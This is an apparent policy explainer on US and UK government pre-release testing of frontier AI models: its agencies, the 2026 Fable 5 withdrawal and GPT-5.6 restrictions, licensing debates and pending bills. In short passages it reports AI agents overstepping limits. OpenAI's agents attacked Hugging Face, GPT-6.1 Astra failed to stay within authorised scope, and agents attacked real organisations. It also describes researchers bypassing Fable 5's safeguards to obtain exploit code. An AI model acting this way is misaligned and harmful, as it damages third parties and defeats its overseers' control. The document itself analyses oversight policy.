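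The other close neighbour is the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that helps British organisations defend their computers.

| Function | UK AISI | National Cyber Security Centre | Sector regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to unreleased models | Main | ? | – | Little visible overlap |
| Tests of models' hacking skills | Main | Part | – | Shared work |
| Biological and chemical tests | Main | – | – | Defence scientists also have expertise |
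| Security advice for organisations | Part | Main | Part | Some overlap |
| Rules for use in a sector | – | – | Main | No overlap |

UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre do different work on the same problem. UK AISI measures how well a model can break into a network, and the Centre can use the result when it advises organisations on protecting their networks. Transformer reports that the two are partners and that UK AISI routinely finds vulnerabilities that other government agencies overlook.

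The comparison is incomplete because GCHQ may run its own tests in secret. Still, Britain seems to have had no public fight like Washington's over which body should test AI models' hacking skills. UK AISI's greater influence probably helps, as does having an intelligence veteran among its leaders. The American center lacks both the money and the standing to insist on a similar arrangement with the NSA.

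### Proposals to strengthen or move the center

OpenAI wants the American center to become the government's main tester. It published its plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), on the day Trump signed his order. Under the plan, Congress would make the center permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. Security and scientific agencies would have to lend the center staff and data for tests involving weapons or hacking. The center would also get access to classified computers and certify private evaluators. Companies could still share models with other testers.

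OpenAI's plan would reduce duplication by requiring agencies with special knowledge to support one evaluator, which is how TRAINS is already supposed to work. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's preference for civilian scientists with the White House's choice of the NSA. OpenAI has an obvious interest in its plan. It has worked with the center for years, and under the plan the center could recommend changes to a model but not block its release. An intelligence agency with secret criteria would be harder to predict. Congress should hear from smaller developers and the security agencies before adopting the proposal, though OpenAI's interest doesn't make it wrong.

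Some lawmakers would rather move the center. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would take it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. A narrower bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's present role into law and allow a study of moving it. Roll Call (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill 29–0 in June, after putting off changes to the center's funding. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, said the center needed adequate money. Given the unanimous vote, few of his colleagues can have thought the center redundant.

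The study would be optional. In the substitute text from the House Science Committee (2026), the commerce secretary has to send Congress the results within 30 days "if" the department carries it out. Transformer's sources said that some lawmakers had discussed more distant homes for the center:

- The Energy Department has nuclear expertise, secure facilities and powerful computers. It also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it could end up testing its partners' models.
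- The War Department, as the administration calls the Defense Department, knows how armed forces use and attack technology. Moving the center there would probably bring more secrecy, and some developers might hesitate to share models with a military customer.
- The State Department has the diplomats to work with foreign institutes, but not comparable laboratories for testing AI.

The Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which may conflict with publishing bad news about a leading American company. That is a fair argument for moving the center, but each alternative has a conflict of its own, and a move would disrupt a small team that has already lost staff. Congress could get much of the benefit of a move by leaving the center at NIST and guaranteeing it security clearances, time on the Energy Department's computers and help from that department's weapons scientists.

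Neither plan is close to happening. Transformer reported in July that the center wouldn't be leaving NIST soon, and the bill will expire in early January unless Congress passes it. The new Democratic majorities could start again, but they may struggle to agree on where to put the center. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Moving the center to another department could cause a similar dispute, since it might change which committee oversees the center.

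## Has government testing delayed the release of AI models?

No developer is known to have postponed a scheduled release because an AI safety institute had not finished its tests. Critics who say the government slows releases have better evidence from June 2026, when the Commerce Department made Anthropic take two models offline and officials persuaded OpenAI to restrict a third. The US center tested models in both cases, but neither restriction came from its voluntary agreements with developers.

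### How to measure a delay

Outsiders can rarely tell how long government testing delayed a model, because they know when it was released but usually not when it would have been released without testing. Developers keep launch dates secret, partly so that competitors can't plan around them, and they change the dates when a model disappoints or a rival launches first. A company that expects government tests may also never draw up a schedule without them.

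A government test can take longer than the delay it causes, because the developer may be doing its own safety checks and engineering at the same time. If both start together and the developer waits for both to finish, the test delays the release only by the number of days it runs past the developer's own work. A 30-day government test adds ten days if that work takes 20 days, and none if it takes 40.

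Under President Trump's June 2026 order, companies may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). This could delay a fast developer's release by several weeks without delaying a slow developer's.

If testers find a serious flaw and the developer spends a week fixing it, testing has delayed the release by a week. Most people would welcome that delay, and a critic who counts it should also count any harm the fix prevented.

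An outsider can estimate when a model would have been released without government testing by looking for launch plans that the company gave its staff or customers. The length of the testers' access also helps, because a two-week test can't by itself have caused a two-month wait. Executives sometimes say what would have happened without testing, but they may blame the government for their own problems, or play down a delay to stay on good terms with officials. The best evidence that testing didn't delay a model is that the company released it while testers were still working.

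CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by September, so outsiders couldn't check how long the tests were supposed to take. This has made any delay from testing harder to estimate.

The main cases are these:

| Model | Dates | Who caused any wait | Power used | Days |
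|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Released 22 October 2024, after US and UK tests | Nobody, on the public record | Voluntary agreements | None known |
| OpenAI's o1 | Released 5 December 2024, after US and UK tests | Nobody, on the public record | Voluntary agreements | None known |
| ChatGPT Agent | UK tests from May 2025; released in July | Nobody, on the public record | Voluntary agreements | None known |
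| Mythos 5 | Offline 12 June 2026; approved for some US organisations 26 June | Commerce Department, at Trump's direction | Export controls | 14, longer for some partners |
| Fable 5 | Offline 12 June 2026; back 1 July | Commerce Department, at Trump's direction | Export controls | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview 26 June 2026; public release 9 July | White House offices and the Commerce Department | A request, with no published order | Probably 0 to 13 |
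| GPT-6 Astra | Training pauses in August 2026; released from 3 September | OpenAI | Its own decision | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Released 22 September 2026 | Nobody, on the public record | None | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October 2026; shelved in September | OpenAI | Its own decision | Open-ended |
| New Anthropic frontier models | Release on hold as of 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Its own decision | Not stated |

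### The tests of 2024 and 2025

The US institute signed its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in late August 2024. Anthropic released the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet about eight weeks later, so any pre-release access under that agreement lasted at most about eight weeks. The US and UK institutes published their joint report on the model four weeks after its release, and their report on OpenAI's o1 about two weeks after that model's release. Neither company waited for a report before releasing its model, and neither seems to have complained that the tests caused a delay.

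The companies could still have left time for testers in their schedules. But the agreements were new and neither company had to wait, so a long delay would be surprising.

UK AISI had been expecting early access for longer. According to TIME, several developers agreed in June 2023 to give the British government priority access to their models. At the AI Safety Summit that November, nine companies agreed to share models with government institutes for testing before release. Politico reported the following spring that much of this hadn't happened. OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models without giving UK AISI early access, and Anthropic had launched its March models without doing so. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to the idea that companies should satisfy a separate tester in every country.

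Politico relied on four people close to the matter, and companies keep tests of unreleased models secret, so the story may have missed some. To the extent that Politico was right, UK AISI was failing at its job, but its testing also couldn't have delayed launches, because companies weren't giving it the models before release.

The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, a short summary of a Financial Times story from February 2024, reports that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found risks. The institute had only begun testing, so the story is better evidence that the companies feared delays than that they had experienced any.

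Britain did not make early access to models compulsory. In November 2024, *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the government seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to hand over their models.

Government testing of ChatGPT Agent overlapped with its launch in 2025. UK AISI began testing about two months before the release, and the US center found two vulnerabilities in the version that customers were already using. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that UK AISI also tested the safeguards of GPT-5, which OpenAI launched that August. OpenAI has praised this work and hasn't said that it postponed either product.

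### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic didn't say that this testing delayed the release.

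Two days after the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the next day. The department's letter, which arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who worked for Anthropic. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

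Lutnick seems to have wanted the models taken offline. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called him back after realising this would have to happen, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* described the directive as the first time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict a model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called it an escalation in the use of export controls.

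Anthropic thought the reason for the directive was weak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code. Cybersecurity experts told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem.

Administration officials, by contrast, told Axios (*They screwed us*) that Anthropic had known someone could get around the safeguards, had released the model anyway and had failed to take the June executive order seriously. They had threatened the company with export controls a couple of weeks earlier because it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first refused to act on Amazon's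 report, but a source close to the company denied this.

Anthropic also says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. If so, cooperating with the government beforehand did not protect the company from an order three days after the launch.

To get the models back online, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding work more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to security commitments before the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. Fable returned on 1 July, but *Fable’s return and fallout* reports that some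 users soon complained about its performance.

Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the standoff lasted two weeks, while The Next Web reported roughly three. The public was without Fable for 19 days, from the evening of 12 June to 1 July. Some partners who used Mythos 5 waited longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating their access on 30 June.

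Strictly speaking, the Commerce Department interrupted a release rather than postponing one. An interruption can do more damage than a postponement because some customers will already have built the model into their work.

### What the US center did in the Anthropic case

Transformer described the center as "only peripherally involved". Chris Fall, then its director, met Anthropic's staff and administration officials for technical talks on the Monday after the directive. But it was Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

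A US official gave Axios a different account. Anthropic had sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem, but the center and the NSA said its changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more changes, and various agency heads gradually approved the result.

Both accounts may be right. The center apparently had little say over whether to impose the controls but more over when Anthropic had done enough to end them. If so, its tests lengthened the withdrawal by the number of days the extra repairs took, which nobody has published.

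Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It is hard to see why the center would have demanded further repairs if it thought so from the start. The official had a reason to emphasise technical objections, because others were blaming the dispute on clashing personalities, and Anthropic had a reason to advertise a favourable opinion from a government tester. Techopedia says the center also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's own post doesn't attribute that number to the center. By then the White House had told the center to stop publishing its assessments, so the center's own account is missing.

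### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, after showing it to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), only about 20 companies could use it at first, and the government had approved each one. OpenAI had thought it might have to release the model in stages, but it hadn't expected officials to vet its customers.

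TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* traces the restrictions to worries at the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. Lutnick also reportedly called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to release the model publicly without prior approval. The government seems not to have issued a legal order, and OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary. But Anthropic's models were still offline, so OpenAI knew what the Commerce Department could do to a company that displeased it.

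The government ran more tests during the preview. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*, citing Axios, says the US center carried them out and OpenAI sent experts to Washington. The Straits Times' *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making ‘many changes’* reports that Altman told CNBC officials had raised concerns and OpenAI had made "many changes". He didn't describe the changes in the reported remarks, so it is hard to judge whether they justified the delay.

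The center tested the model, but this doesn't show that it chose the release date. Transformer called the center's role peripheral in this case too, and Quartz (2026) reported that Altman mentioned Lutnick and the treasury secretary when he described the process. Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* notes that the authorities hadn't confirmed Axios's report of Commerce Department approval. A White House official told Axios that there had been no "green light", because OpenAI didn't need one.

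OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Some of that wait might have happened anyway. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI had planned to spend two more weeks before the launch, until about 10 July, having people try to break the model's safeguards. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI also gave a reason of its own for a phased release: its tests couldn't capture every way someone might use the model.

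However, Altman told his staff that the full release would be delayed and that the government had asked for the limited preview. OpenAI complained publicly that this kind of process keeps the company's best tools from the people who need them. It may have scheduled the extra two weeks of tests because it knew the public release would have to wait. The request therefore probably caused some delay, but there is no good evidence that it caused more than 13 days.

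Even a short delay can hurt a developer commercially. Fable 5 didn't return until 1 July, so a public launch on 26 June would have given OpenAI five days without one of its strongest competitors.

### The September 2026 releases

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI.

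Politico published its story two days after the launch, so the American request had delayed the British testers but not the release to customers. US officials apparently still wanted to review the models then, which suggests the companies hadn't waited for the American tests to finish either. Neither company had confirmed the story to Kelly when he published it.

These releases suggest that the June restrictions had not become routine. They may also reflect how officials judged these particular models, since officials have less reason to intervene when an update adds only modest hacking capabilities.

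### Delays the companies chose

Developers themselves imposed several of the longer pauses in 2026. OpenAI said in August that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It had also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet its new security controls. It began releasing Astra on 3 September. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an earlier launch date, so the effect of these pauses on the release is unknown.

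The case of GPT-6.1 Astra is clearer, partly because outsiders know roughly when the model would have come out, which is unusual. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests.

Anthropic announced more pauses on 30 November. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company would hold back its newest model for six weeks. But Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* says that the six-week delay applies to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which will start in January instead of November, and that the pause on releasing new models is separate.

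Scripps News is probably right. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei says Anthropic had paused the general release of new models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, but he doesn't give a number of weeks. He also says the company had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

Amodei called the delays costly. Anthropic had gone public only 11 days earlier, so investors had a new reason to care about its launch dates. He also hoped that other companies would follow Anthropic's example, which gave him a reason to draw attention to the cost. OpenAI has similarly warned its customers and investors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* reports that a spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow OpenAI's releases.

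Companies can also avoid a delay by releasing a more restricted product. In *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, Anthropic explains that it launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and refined it later. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Biologists got the model sooner, but it refused some harmless questions. Counting only the days of delay leaves out these refusals and the harmless coding requests that Fable blocked after its return.

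Developers make these choices under government influence. The Wall Street Journal reported on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before Altman and other executives signed the voluntary accord with Trump, and both companies had seen what happened to Fable. They may have held models back partly to avoid another order from Washington. But they also had commercial reasons to wait, because a model that attacks strangers' computers could bring lawsuits and drive customers away.

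### Voluntary testing and government intervention

The claim that voluntary testing by the institutes delays releases is unproven and probably wrong for most releases. Launch schedules could hide small delays, but developers have criticised the government when it got in their way, as Anthropic did over the export controls and OpenAI did over the GPT-5.6 preview. Neither company seems to have complained similarly about the institutes' tests. OpenAI asked Congress to strengthen the center in June, and Anthropic promised government testers earlier access and more computing power when Fable returned. A company that had lost weeks to slow testing would have been less likely to do either, though Anthropic made its promises just after the government had shown it could shut down the company's best models.

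This judgment would change if a launch plan showed that a company had a model ready and was waiting only for an institute's results. Congress could ask developers for such plans, and for the dates when each institute received a model and finished testing it.

Government intervention other than testing has restricted access. The Commerce Department withdrew public access to Fable for 19 days, and officials probably delayed GPT-5.6 by up to 13 days. In Fable's case, the government used export controls, which it would still have if Congress abolished the center. For GPT-5.6, it relied on a request from officials powerful enough to make refusal risky. Analysts quoted by the Hindustan Times in June expected companies to have trouble planning releases if they feared national security officials would hold up their models. Companies may now allow extra time for such holdups, which would cause delays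 that outsiders couldn't see.

Critics can still argue that early access makes such interventions easier. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, which gave them time to object before the public could use it. But the government can also act without a tester's warning. It took Fable offline after a call from Amazon. By then, the model was already on sale and government testers had examined its safeguards.

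## Is voluntary testing a step toward licensing?

Some innovation-side critics expect voluntary testing to lead to compulsory licensing in stages. Developers would first get used to submitting their models. Customers, courts and government buyers would then expect the tests, so a developer that refused would lose sales or legal protection. Congress would then make the tests compulsory, and eventually no model could be released without passing them. Anthropic did not need a licence to release Fable 5, though the government used other means to take the model offline.

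Critics want to stop the process early because each stage looks like a small addition to the one before. But this route leads to licensing only if all four stages happen. If, for illustration, each stage had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of reaching licensing would be about 24%. Lawmakers could also skip these stages and require licensing after a disaster, in which case the voluntary tests would not have caused the licensing.

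### Cruz's warning and the calls for licensing

In a statement during the July 2024 committee debate on putting the US institute into law, Ted Cruz warned that the committee was taking "the first steps following the Europeans to heavy-handed AI regulation" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). He thought that wealthy AI companies exaggerated the danger of their products, placed former employees in government to write the rules, and then applauded the new bureaucracy. He didn't explain how a voluntary test would become compulsory. He also accepted that Congress could already guard against some risks, such as cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

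Cruz had good reason to think that influential people wanted licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licensing body that September. Jade Leung, now at UK AISI, co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which discussed licensing as one way to enforce safety standards.

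These proposals show that some supporters of testing hoped for licensing, but not that testing would lead to it. Altman later changed his mind, telling Cruz's committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### From voluntary tests to an expectation

President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or single arithmetic steps, to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies didn't have to ask permission to release anything. When President Trump repealed the order, policy moved from compulsory reporting to voluntary testing, the opposite of what the critics feared.

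Voluntary testing did become normal among the leading American developers. The first two signed testing agreements in 2024, and five had done so by May 2026. But the expectation that developers would allow outside testing is older than the institute. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House that outsiders would test their models before release. They would still have been under pressure to allow this without an institute.

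There is less evidence that developers now need the tests to sell their products or defend themselves in court. The legal defence in Colorado's 2024 AI act came close, but it depended on following general guidance, not on passing the institute's tests. No rule seems to make the US center's tests a condition of sale, even to federal agencies.

Some companies would welcome a closer link between testing and the right to operate. Tribune News Service's *Ted Cruz's Campaign to Keep Government Out of AI* reported in 2025 that technology lobbyists wanted a testing protocol that would give AI firms government-backed certification while letting them operate as they saw fit. If customers came to rely on the certificate, a developer without one would struggle to compete, even if the law didn't require certification.

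A voluntary promise can also gain legal force without a new statute. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their promises in the September 2026 accord. Cato, a libertarian think tank, counts this as an advantage because it gives the government a way to deal with bad actors.

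### Attempts to put testing into law

The Future of AI Innovation Act, which Cruz opposed in July 2024, would have made the institute permanent without giving it the power to compel anyone. The bill's lead sponsor, Maria Cantwell, stressed that the institute's guidelines and standards were voluntary, MeriTalk reported. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but it never became law.

Cruz could have made a stronger case by citing another bill the committee approved that day. John Thune's AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act would have required NIST to monitor for dangerous AI activity and given the Commerce Department power to enforce rules, according to Tribune News Service. That bill, which also failed, would have put measurement and enforcement under one department, as critics feared.

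Cantwell went further in October 2026, when she published a framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework would also require developers to report serious safety incidents promptly, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Critics can fairly point out that she spoke of voluntary standards in 2024 and wanted a compulsory duty two years later. But AI agents attacked real organisations in between, which would have been a reason to change her mind even if the institute had never existed.

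In Britain, voluntary testing has not led to compulsory testing, although Labour openly planned that step. Before the 2024 election, Peter Kyle said a Labour government would replace the voluntary testing arrangements with a statutory code, and the party's manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Labour won, but the government still has not introduced a frontier AI bill. UK AISI has tested models for three years without any power to stop their release.

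### What the June 2026 order requires

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is Executive Order 14409. Section 3 of the White House text sets out a process with three parts:

1. Security agencies build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
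3. The developer and the government work together to choose partners for early access, partly to help protect critical infrastructure such as power and water systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

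The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines, and section 3(c) rules out reading section 3 as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This answers the licensing charge directly, but it protects developers less than it may seem to, because it limits only what section 3 authorises. Another part of the order preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic.

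Commentators disagree about how voluntary the process is. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* relied on the order's text and reported that companies could decline without penalty. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) warned that participation might be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. The Next Web is right about the law, but Mondaq's warning better fits the following weeks, when OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request while Anthropic's models were still offline.

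Secrecy gives officials more room to apply pressure. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that because the benchmark is classified, developers will have to talk to the government to learn whether it covers their models. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release can be reasonable, but worries that a process built on White House discretion will become permanent. She suggests publishing the level of ability that triggers a review and keeping the tests secret. Export rules already work this way, with public thresholds for encryption strength and computer hardware performance.

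The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres check the standard and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Both proposals would make it harder for an official to delay a model for reasons unrelated to security.

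Critics should probably worry more about this kind of informal control than about a licensing statute. Under a statute, the conditions would at least be public and developers could go to court. A developer that delays a launch because an official phoned its chief executive has neither protection, and Congress never has to vote on the arrangement.

### Gold Eagle

The order also required an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days. The administration launched it under the name Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

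The Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with flaws in software, not permission to release AI models. AI can now find so many vulnerabilities that several companies may waste effort scanning the same program, and the volunteers who maintain much open-source software may not have time to fix everything. The clearinghouse collects reports of flaws, verifies them, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the repairs. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that engineers from industry and government do this work together, though the administration would not name the companies involved.

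Companies join Gold Eagle voluntarily, and the order sets no penalty for staying out, though a company that stays out might learn of some flaws later than its competitors. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) gave the clearinghouse no role in approving models, so Gold Eagle is poor evidence of a move toward licensing.

### The bills before Congress

Two days after Trump signed the order, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released their draft Great American AI Act. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they called the voluntary reviews an important step, then argued that Congress should build a national framework. This is close to what the critics predicted, although the center would have licensed only auditors, not models.

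The draft would also have blocked some state AI laws for three years, which Transformer reported left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. On 23 July the sponsors introduced part of it as the FRONTIER Act, which leaves out the center. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a new under secretary of commerce would license the auditors and that the bill provides no dedicated budget for the office.

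The main federal proposals differ most in whether they would let the government stop a release:

| Proposal | What developers would have to do | Could the government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Frontier companies hire a licensed auditor | Not through the audits | Never introduced as a whole |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nothing new; it puts the center's present role into law | No | Approved by the House Science Committee in June |
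| FRONTIER Act | Publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo audits | Yes, by emergency order | In committee; Trahan is revising it |
| American AI Security Act | Submit covered models to the NSA before release | Yes, in most cases | In committee since November |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would leave testing voluntary. According to Transformer, it also calls for a study of whether the center should have more powers. A critic might see the study as a first step toward enforcement, but Congress would have to pass another law to grant those powers.

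The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same main threshold as Biden's order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a developer would need a licensed auditor if, over three years, it had more than $5bn in revenue and spent at least $10bn on AI development. The auditor would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That standard leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment, since nobody can measure the risk or the benefits precisely.

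An auditor would also have a strong reason to be strict. Under the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) text, the government would revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out not to meet the standard, unless the auditor could show that it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. Auditors might therefore demand more repairs than they thought necessary, to protect themselves. Developers could still release a model without making those repairs, but they would probably be uneasy about doing so.

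A different part of the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk. The auditor would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

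Licensing keeps a model off the market until the government approves it, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let a model go on sale unless the government intervened. That difference may matter little to a developer facing a 90-day suspension, but models that raise no alarm would not have to wait for approval.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might protect developers from improvised orders, but officials could still cite a different danger and use export controls. A government that wanted to act as it did against Fable would probably try something like this.

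The American AI Security Act comes closest to licensing. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler's bill would give the NSA 30 days to review a covered model, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before release, but could proceed without them if the government missed its deadline, so officials couldn't block a model by delaying. Gottheimer argues that voluntary testing is no substitute for national security oversight. The bill would make an optional 30-day review compulsory, as the critics predicted, but the review would be done by the NSA rather than the center.

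In earlier bills too, lawmakers who wanted to block dangerous models repeatedly chose a body other than the institute. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes a proposal for a new AI Safety Review Office and a ban on releasing risky models. The proposal expired without becoming law. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme at the Energy Department. Senator Mark Warner's proposed SAFE AI Act is a partial exception. Crowell & Moring describes it as a process led by NIST to test and verify models, but doesn't say whether a model would have to pass.

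### State laws and the next Congress

California, New York and Illinois have moved faster than the federal government and passed laws on frontier developers. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's limits on state rules target all three. The limits apply to rules on transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

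These state rules are regulation, and complying with three sets of them may be expensive for a company. But they fall short of licensing and don't depend on federal testing. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, explains in *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* that the sponsors wanted a single federal baseline partly to reduce this fragmentation. Critics of licensing may therefore have to choose between a federal audit law they dislike and a growing number of state audit laws.

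Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, so the bill could lose its main Republican supporter. Like the other pending bills, it will expire in early January.

The new Democratic majorities will make compulsory rules more likely, but Trump can still veto them. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, on the latest count in Lau and colleagues. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it would be hard to win that many Republicans without weakening the rules until they were of little use. He hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation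 with roots in effective altruism, and he wants a strong law, so he has no reason to exaggerate the obstacles. He also notes that Congress can attach AI provisions to bills it has to pass, which are harder for a president to veto.

### Did the institute's testing lead to these powers?

The export controls that stopped Fable rest on a 2018 statute, passed five years before the Commerce Department founded the institute. The center had little to do with the decision to use them.

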